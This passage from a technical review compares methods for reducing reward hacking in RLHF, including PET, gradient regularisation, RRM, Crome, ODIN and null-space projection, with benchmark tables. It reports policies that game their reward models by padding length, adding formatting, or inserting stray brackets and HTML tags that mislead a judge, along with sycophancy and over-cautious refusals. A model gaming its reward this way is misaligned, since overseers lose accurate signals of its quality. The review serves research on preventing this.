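SamPO improved the win rate in all four cases and shortened the answers in three, but it made the Reddit summaries longer. Tulu 2's answers averaged 262 tokens before training, so SamPO removed only about 30% of the length that DPO added to them. Much of the remaining increase may come from the labels, which SamPO does not change.

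The paper also had people judge whether answers from a much larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B, were acceptable in reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. On average, they accepted 70.0% of answers before preference training, 72.0% with DPO and 78.2% with SamPO. These ratings are better evidence of quality than GPT-4's judgments, but they do not show how much length contributed.

Removing the reference policy altogether can instead make answers too short. SimPO, another method that Lu and colleagues tested, uses the average log-probability of each token under the policy without comparing it with a reference. On Anthropic's data, its answers averaged 15 tokens. In one example, it answered "Sure!" where the labelled data had an offer to provide some links. GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the original model's 78.9% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee that answers are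 useful, even when they are short.

### Making the reward model pessimistic

A KL penalty discourages unusual answers whether or not the reward model has overrated them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to correct the reward model's overestimates directly so that they can train the policy without the penalty.

Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It first uses best-of-n to find the answers that the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

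(average score of the best-of-n answers − average score of a reference policy's answers) + w · (loss on the preference labels).

The first part lowers the scores of the answers that a policy would be most likely to exploit. The second part, weighted by w, keeps the reward model consistent with the labels. An answer can keep its high score if the labels support it, but loses it if the reward model was extrapolating beyond them.

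On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with an ordinary reward model beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time. With PET, this rose to 39.2%. The researchers also trained a policy using PPO with no KL penalty. It moved far from the reference policy but still performed as well as or better than several other methods, including DPO and χPO, so a large divergence was not harmful in itself.

Xu and colleagues measure overall quality, so these results do not show whether the policy relied less on length or formatting. PET is also better suited to correcting errors that the labels do not rule out than biases in the labels themselves. If labelers consistently chose longer answers, lowering the scores of long answers would increase the loss on the labels, so the second part of the formula would work against the change.

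### Penalising steep gradients

The most recent comparison replaces the KL penalty with a limit on how steeply the reward changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploitation often occurs at narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer greatly alters its score. A gradient measures how quickly the policy's average reward changes as training adjusts its parameters. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

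E[r] − γ · ‖gradient of E[r]‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy make little difference to its reward.

They compared this with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using versions of the open Qwen 2.5 models. In one experiment, the reward model learned chat preferences from GPT-4.1 nano's labels, and GPT-4.1 nano also judged the finished policies against reference answers. In two others, the policy solved school maths problems, and either a program or a small language model checked its answers. The table gives the policy's true accuracy in both cases.

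| Training | Chat win rate (3 billion parameters) | Maths accuracy, program as checker (1.5 billion) | Maths accuracy, model judge (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

In the chat experiment, the KL penalty raised the win rate by 8.6 points over runs with no penalty, even though Ackermann and colleagues also stopped those runs when their training win rate suggested they were best. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty did no more than early stopping. The algorithm may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a form of GRPO with only one update per batch of answers, so their runs lacked the restraint that PPO applies to repeated updates.

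When a program checked the answers, the penalty made little difference to the larger maths model and lowered a smaller one's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The penalty mattered much more when a model judged the answers, and without it the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. In the corresponding runs with a smaller model, the model added excessive brackets and new HTML tags that misled the judge.

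This is the clearest case here of a KL penalty limiting a formatting artifact. It also fits the theory, because the reference policy would rarely write strings of stray brackets and tags. Ordinary lists and bold text are much more common, and they increased in the runs by Zhang and colleagues despite a KL penalty.

The results also help explain why developers often drop the penalty when a program can check the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and OLMo dropped it, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Dropping the penalty in that setting is weak evidence that it is safe to drop it with a reward model trained on preference labels.

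Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference at regular intervals. In theory, resets only act like a smaller β, but in practice they worked better than any single β the researchers tried. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no improvement (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them). A larger reward model from the Skywork series stood in for human judges, so any bias it has towards length or formatting would count as quality in these figures.

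Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a wrong answer if the reward model's error is broad and flat instead of narrow and steep. They did not see this happen and know of no reward model with such an error. But a preference for length might be an error of this kind, since adding or removing a sentence usually changes the score only a little. They compared methods by win rate and accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether gradient regularisation would stop a policy from gradually writing longer answers.

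## Do changes to the reward model's representation work better?

Changing the reward model can remove much of its preference for long answers, and policies trained on the changed models have often written shorter answers that judges preferred. A KL penalty discourages every kind of change to the policy and leaves the reward for padding in place. If the reward model no longer favours length, padding earns no extra reward, and the policy can still change in other ways.

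Researchers have trained policies on some of the changed reward models, but have tested others only on benchmarks or by using them to pick the best of several answers. Most of the work concerns length, and much less of it concerns formatting.

### Balancing the length of chosen and rejected answers

The most direct approach is to stop length from predicting the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped training pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. They then balanced the groups. For example, if pairs with a chosen answer 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs with a chosen answer 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two were the same size.

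They also tried adding pairs instead of removing them. In each new pair, the "preferred" answer had lost the original comparison for that prompt, and the "rejected" answer came from a different prompt. The reward model could get these pairs right only by checking whether an answer fitted the prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
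| Accuracy, added pairs | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with length, added pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. The balanced model did worse than always choosing the longer answer, which would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. It had evidently learned little about quality from these labels, although the smaller training set may have contributed. The added pairs reduced the correlation less but did not lower accuracy.

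Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on most of these reward models. The best result came from the balanced Stack data. That policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 after standard PPO, and it won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. The judges were models that may favour longer answers, so a win for much shorter ones is more convincing. On RLCD, the balanced policy was slightly shorter than the standard one (82 tokens against 94) and won 44% of comparisons. The paper gives no policy result for the balanced WebGPT model.

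A weaker correlation between reward and length did not always lead to shorter answers. With the added pairs, the RLCD policy averaged 112 tokens, more than the standard policy, even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, builds a full training method on the idea of mixing answers from different prompts. The method distinguishes quality, which depends on the prompt, from artifacts such as bold text, which stay the same when an answer is paired with a different prompt.

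For each prompt, the researchers combined its chosen and rejected answers with four answers from two other prompts. If only one answer in a new pair was written for the prompt, they labelled it the winner, even if it had lost the original comparison. If neither was, they labelled the pair a tie, to train the reward model to give each answer a 50% chance of winning.

Suppose chosen answers often contain bold text. For a question about cooking, a bolded answer about train timetables now loses to an unbolded answer about cooking and ties with an unbolded answer about tax. Bold text therefore predicts the label less well across the dataset. The same holds for any other artifact, including ones nobody has identified.

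This gives 14 new pairs for every original one. The researchers randomly sampled half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and lengths were more evenly balanced in the expanded set.

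In principle, a reward model trained with this method could still learn to favor longer answers. It could check whether each answer fits the prompt and, if both do, choose the longer one. This rule would correctly rank every pair with one irrelevant answer, but it would still exploit the length bias in the original pairs, which remain in the training set.

In practice, RRM reduced length considerably. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. They used each to rank Gemma-2-9b-it's own answers, then trained policies with DPO on the best and worst answers. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares each policy's answers with GPT-4's. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

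| Reward model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 8.44 |

The RRM policy wrote answers 29% shorter and still won slightly more often, even before any correction for length. The ties most directly train a model to ignore artifacts, but they made almost no difference, so most of the benefit must have come from pairs in which a relevant answer beat an irrelevant one.

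On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the hard chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

They also planted an artifact, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training both reward models. They then added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of a fresh set of answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. They didn't train a policy on either of these reward models, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would have learned to use the phrase.

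### Rewriting answers to change their quality

RRM teaches a reward model what to ignore but gives it no new examples of good and bad answers to the same prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds such examples with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen answer in a new pair.

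A rewrite can introduce artifacts such as extra length. If a clearer explanation is also longer, the new pair would teach the reward model to favour length again. Crome therefore also places both versions under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. Neither version answers that prompt, so the reward model has to learn that extra length alone doesn't make a response better.

For a tie, the loss is

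−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and an ordinary reward model, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

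| | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety. Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat pairs here and in two of the five other comparisons, which used different base models or a reward model that reads both answers together. Crome's higher average is therefore weak evidence that it ignores presentation better than RRM does.

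reWordBench is a more relevant test, which alters answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With a Gemma-2-9B-IT model that reads both answers together, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Versions of Crome with ties also did better than a version without them. This differs from the result for RRM, perhaps because Crome's rewritten pairs can introduce new artifacts that the ties then cancel.

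The tests with generated answers used best-of-n selection without policy training. Crome and RRM each selected its highest-scoring answer out of 32, and GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45.5% of cases, RRM's better in 22.0%, and the rest as ties. Length and formatting also affect GPT-4's ratings, and the comparison did not correct for this.

### A separate output for length

A reward model can also learn the length bias in a part that developers later throw away. *ODIN*, whose KL settings the previous section described, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One head produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, so the heads together can still account for a labeler's choice of a long answer.

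A second term in the loss decides which head takes on the length bias:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

Training reduces this quantity by pushing the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's correlation with length towards 1. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different aspects of the representation. The researchers also fixed the size of each head's weights, because otherwise the quality head could satisfy these terms by scoring every answer zero.

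Suppose a long answer gets 1 point for quality and 2 for length, and a short one gets 1.5 for quality and 0.5 for length. The totals are 3 and 2, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the long answer. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on only the quality scores, which favour the short answer by half a point.

The reward models were trained on about 22,000 human-labelled pairs from OpenAssistant. Using two heads reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Balancing the WebGPT data had lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

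The quality head was still sensitive to length despite the near-zero correlation. The researchers split the test pairs by which answer was longer.

| | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When labelers chose the shorter answer, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. Those scores may have been right, since the longer answers may have been better. The correlation between score and length may also be the wrong target, because ODIN calculates it over a batch of answers to many different prompts. It can be zero across the batch while longer answers still score higher within each prompt.

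The researchers trained policies on ODIN's quality head with both PPO and ReMax. At the same average length, these policies had higher win scores from GPT-4 than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs also used reward clipping or a length penalty and had a larger computing budget. The advantage held for answers of 210 tokens or more. On 60 prompts, eight college students compared policies whose answers were about equally long and preferred those trained with ODIN. Some of the best ODIN policies still gave longer answers after training, averaging 260 tokens compared with 220 before.

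Liu and colleagues also trained a DPO policy with ODIN for comparison with RRM. That policy wrote the shortest answers, at 1,559 characters, but its length-corrected win rate was 48.3%, against 52.5% for RRM. Its uncorrected win rate was 37.1%, lower than the ordinary policy's 41.1%. ODIN targets only length, so some of RRM's advantage may come from reducing other artifacts.

To use a separate head, developers have to name the artifact and measure it. Length is easy to measure because every answer has one. Many answers have no bold text or lists, and developers can't calculate a correlation with bold text in a batch that has none. The ODIN experiments covered only length, so they don't show whether a separate head would work for formatting.

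### Separating the labeler's goal from the prompt

ODIN separates the length score from the quality score, but the representation they share can still mix the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried to change the representation itself, though for a confounder unrelated to style. In Anthropic's preference data, labelers who judged which answer was more helpful mostly saw ordinary requests, while those who judged which was less harmful saw prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A reward model can therefore fail to separate what labelers wanted from the kind of prompt they were reading.

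Other researchers had added synthetic labels to this dataset so that every pair had a verdict for both goals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to vary how often the goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always. They compared three designs:

- The base model receives the labeler's goal as an extra input.
- The multi-head model builds one shared representation of the prompt and answer, with a separate output for each goal.
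- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the goal from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make these guesses fail, while the two outputs still have to fit the labels.

The adversarial design should remove information about the prompt type, because that information reveals the goal. The table shows accuracy on new pairs where the goal and prompt type did not match.

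| Training pairs with matching goal and prompt | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most when confounding was strong but not complete. At 90%, only 3,000 of the 30,000 training pairs went against the correlation, yet the model scored 3 points higher than the base model. At 100%, all three designs failed, and the more elaborate ones did slightly worse than the simple one. At that setting, the harmlessness output was never trained on ordinary requests, so it had no data on how to score them. Accuracy on matching pairs did not reflect this failure, since the adversarial model scored 68.4% on them at 100%, as high as at any other setting.

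These models were small networks on top of Llama 3's fixed representation, and the researchers did not train a policy on them. The method also needs a record of each labeler's goal, which most datasets lack. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model's design have inherent limits and recommend collecting better data. For example, developers could ask labelers for their reasons or show them two answers that differ in only one feature.

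An information bottleneck, which the InfoRM reward model uses, does not need such a record. It limits how much information the representation can hold about an answer beyond what helps predict the label, which can filter out irrelevant detail. But when biased labels favor an artifact, that artifact helps predict the label, so a bottleneck alone does not push the model to discard it.

### Removing a direction after training

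Developers often use reward models that someone else has trained, and retraining them is expensive. Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Its last layer usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score, r = w · h, where w is the list of weights.

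To find how the model represents length, Fein and colleagues collect h for long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. They subtract the average for the short solutions from the average for the long ones and rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p. They then remove the part of every new h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

This operation is called null-space projection. Putting h′ into the last layer gives the edited score:

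r′ = w · h − (p · h)(w · p).

Here p · h measures how far an answer lies along the length direction, and w · p is how much the reward score changes per unit in that direction. The edit subtracts their product, which is the length direction's contribution to the score, so two answers that differ only along p get the same score.

Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 points per unit along the length direction, and a long answer lies 4 units along it and a short one 1 unit. If their original scores are 3.0 and 1.9, the edit subtracts 2.0 and 0.5, leaving 1.0 and 1.4, so the short answer now scores higher. If the model instead subtracts 0.5 points per unit, the same formula gives the long answer 2 points back, so the edit can correct a penalty on length as well as a bonus.

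### Leading reward models that penalise verbosity

Several of the best recent reward models need a correction of this second kind. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem in GSM8K 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be much wordier, at 477 words on average. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it saw the original or the wordier version.

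| Reward model | Chose the 171-word correct solution | Chose the 477-word version | Chose the 477-word version after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older OpenAssistant model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that one was much longer. The four recent models had the opposite bias. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was wordy, so they often preferred a shorter, incorrect one. Skywork-Llama led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared.

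Fein and colleagues attribute the preference for short answers to overcorrection, because the developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long ones. A policy could exploit this bias too, by leaving out explanation that a reader needs.

The edit closed most of the gap for three of the recent models. Skywork-Llama's 2-point improvement was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across all five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

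Reward models can reasonably mark down verbose answers, but they go wrong when the penalty outweighs correctness. The small model that wrote the longer versions may also have introduced mistakes or confusing steps, which would justify some of the lower scores. Across the pooled prompts in RewardBench 2, the same four models give higher scores to longer answers. The edit raised the AllenAI model's correlation between score and length on that benchmark from 0.37 to 0.44. A correction learned from padded maths solutions can therefore push scores the wrong way on other prompts.

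### Why the edit works for hedging but not for sycophancy

The same method largely removed the penalty on expressed uncertainty. To find the direction, Fein and colleagues compared the same answers with and without hedging. Before the edit, adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain.

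The edited models penalized hedging less on questions where they couldn't identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Qwen 8B had originally preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one almost every time. After the edit, it did so 70% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 50% of the time when it couldn't. This is closer to what developers want, since hedging is more appropriate when the answer is uncertain.

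Removing the directions for numerical or verbal confidence ratings needs more care, because some reward models use these ratings sensibly. Removing them completely from Skywork-Qwen 8B raised the correlation between its preferred rating and its ability to find the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.39. The same change lowered Skywork-Llama's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, but removing only half of each component left it unchanged.

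The edit failed for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In this test, the user asks a question and suggests a right or wrong answer ("I think the answer is ..."). The reward models favoured the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly without a suggestion.

Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's representation for agreeing with the user and removed it. For the AllenAI model on MMLU, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer only 37% of the time, down from 83%. On GSM8K, the edit made the model agree with wrong suggestions more often and use correct ones to fix its mistakes less often.

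The reason is that a single direction in the representation captures much of the difference between long and short solutions. In the four recent models, a simple linear classifier told the two apart with a score of at least 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed one direction, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. For hedging, they fell from between 0.81 and 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.56.

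The same kind of classifier could barely distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, scoring 0.49 to 0.77. Helpful and harmful agreement seem to involve much the same direction, so removing it takes away both. Length and hedging are easier to correct for because a developer can remove most of their signal while leaving the reward model able to recognise a correct answer.

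Some biases involving surface features are also hard to remove. The reward models scored text slightly higher or lower if it resembled the writing of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues classify this bias, like sycophancy, as one that a simple linear edit can't fix. They did not test bold text or lists.

### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on their edited reward models. The closest they came was a best-of-64 test, with answers written by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, they estimated a new length direction by comparing the two longest of 64 answers with the two shortest for each of 293 prompts. These answers differed in content as well as length, so the direction may have included some useful information.

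On 512 new prompts, the edit reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, answers chosen by the edited version had a higher length-corrected win rate than those chosen by the original. For the AllenAI model, the edited version's answers did worse, winning 46%.

On GSM8K, the reward models chose the correct answer 62.8% of the time on average after the edit, up from 62.1% before. All of the gain came from the older OpenAssistant model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four recent models did not improve on average, although the edit had helped them greatly with the wordy solutions. Ordinary answers to a maths problem probably differ in length much less than 171 and 477 words do, so the bias seldom affected which one the reward model chose.

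The researchers also compared their edit with an earlier calibration method that doesn't change the reward model's representation. It estimates how scores change with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. The calibration reduced the correlation between score and length in the pooled AlpacaEval answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

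A length correction that looks successful on pooled data could still teach a policy to write answers that are too short. Suppose one prompt asks for a detailed recipe and gets long answers with high scores, while another asks for a capital city and gets short answers with low scores. Scores rise with length across all the answers, even if length makes no difference among the answers to either prompt. Subtracting points for every extra word would then give the reward model a new bias towards shorter recipes.

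## Does removing one artifact lead the model to exploit another?

It can, but the direct evidence from language models comes mostly from one small experiment. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and four colleagues, describes a problem in which a developer stops a reward model from favouring one artifact, such as length, and the policy trained on it then relies more on another, such as a confident tone.

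Removing the reward for one artifact can lead the model to exploit another more, because artifacts are correlated with each other and with quality. Suppose that length, confidence and quality are normally distributed under the reference policy, that the reward model adds 1 point per standard deviation of each, and that the KL coefficient β is 1. Longer answers hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The reward for confidence alone would raise the policy's average confidence by 1 standard deviation, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5, so the net rise is 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by the full 1, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

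In general, removing a reward of *a* points per standard deviation of length changes another feature by

−ρ · a / β

standard deviations, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length under the reference policy. By this formula, artifacts that are more common in short answers should increase, and those that are more common in long answers, as bullet points often are, should decrease. A stronger KL penalty makes all these changes smaller but doesn't reverse them.

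Excessive agreement with the user may be another artifact of short answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users thought the poster had. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. But when the same models gave a separate one-word verdict, whether it sided with the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the response.

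### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test the idea in training, the researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama, and β was 0.02. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

reward = score − λ · tokens / 100.

They did four runs of 600 steps at each λ of 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

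| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. MMLU accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. When asked "are you sure?" after an answer, the policies showed no significant change in how often they abandoned correct answers.

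Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model giving hedged answers lower scores. Hedges add words, so a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not count hedges in the trained policies' answers or test whether confidence had come to affect the reward more. A length penalty would discourage hedging even if hedging had no effect on the reward model's scores.

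The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Only 4 of those 19 points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from lower accuracy. The policy may have become worse at recalling facts for some other reason while stating about the same confidence. The researchers did not measure refusals, though they think a rise in refusals is unlikely to explain the result.

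At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without the penalty. Each policy answered 1,000 questions, so most of the uncertainty at λ = 8 must come from differences between the four runs. The changes at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of what four runs can detect.

The penalty was also crude, because the researchers chose λ in advance instead of estimating how strongly the reward model favoured length. There was little length bias to correct. Among answers to the same chat prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length, and training without the penalty added 12 tokens to the average answer. At λ = 8, answers became shorter than they were before training. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer pushes hard for short answers, which is not quite the same as removing a bias towards length.

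An earlier experiment found a different side effect. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO with a similar penalty. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training, which the researchers blamed on over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but didn't measure whether the penalty made refusals more common.

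### What the runs without a length penalty say about KL

At λ = 0, the policy's accuracy and stated confidence stayed at about their original levels, so ordinary RLHF did not cause the decline under these settings. The researchers did not train a comparison policy without the KL penalty (β = 0), so we can't tell whether the penalty prevented exploitation. The small change could also be explained by the reward model's weak preference for length, the short training, or the 256-token limit, which left answers little room to grow.

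The runs where accuracy fell used the same KL penalty. At λ = 8, shortening the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points. With β at 0.02, that gain offsets the penalty for 136 nats of divergence, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy. A larger β might have protected accuracy, but it would probably have kept answers longer too.

### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

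Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench. They might confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer. But the trained policy writes different answers, and the artifacts may be related to each other differently in those.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the fixed answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The table adapts their example to the three features from the start of this section. The true reward depends only on quality, and the correction removes the reward for length.

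| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the reference policy, whose answers have the correlations shown. The reward model, the correction and the fixed answers are the same in all four, so any score calculated from those answers must also be the same, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

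In the published example, length and the second artifact are positively correlated, so the correction makes the second artifact less common. This still counts as substitution if quality falls, because the paper's definition includes a change in either direction. If the correlation is negative, as in the table, the second artifact becomes more common, and the proof still holds.

The proof shows only that such cases exist, and tests on fixed answers can still be useful, though imperfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself cites a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) of ten reward models trained with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance, as judged by other reward models, and 0.61 with PPO performance.

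The proof has an exception when the fixed answers come from the reference policy and β is known. A developer can then weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

To tell the four outcomes apart, the researchers recommend training one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, or using each reward model to select answers by best-of-n. Developers can then compare the two sets of answers on true reward and on how often each of the other artifacts appears. A second proof shows that these measurements are enough, which is almost true by definition because the outcomes are defined by them. The measurements are difficult to make because developers need a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of artifacts to check, and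 a result showing no new exploitation covers only the artifacts on that list.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. If quality falls and no other artifact changes, they suggest repeating the test with a weaker correction. If quality improves at some lower strength, the original correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

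### Two length corrections under best-of-n

The researchers also tested the two length corrections that Fein and colleagues compared, calibration and null-space projection, with the same best-of-64 method on AlpacaEval prompts. The results for each reward model show more than the averages in the previous section. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before.

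| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
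| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Among answers to the same prompt, calibration made all three Skywork models prefer shorter ones and strengthened the AllenAI model's existing preference for them. On GSM8K maths problems, however, it left all four recent models with a stronger link between length and score, with longer solutions scoring higher. The accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

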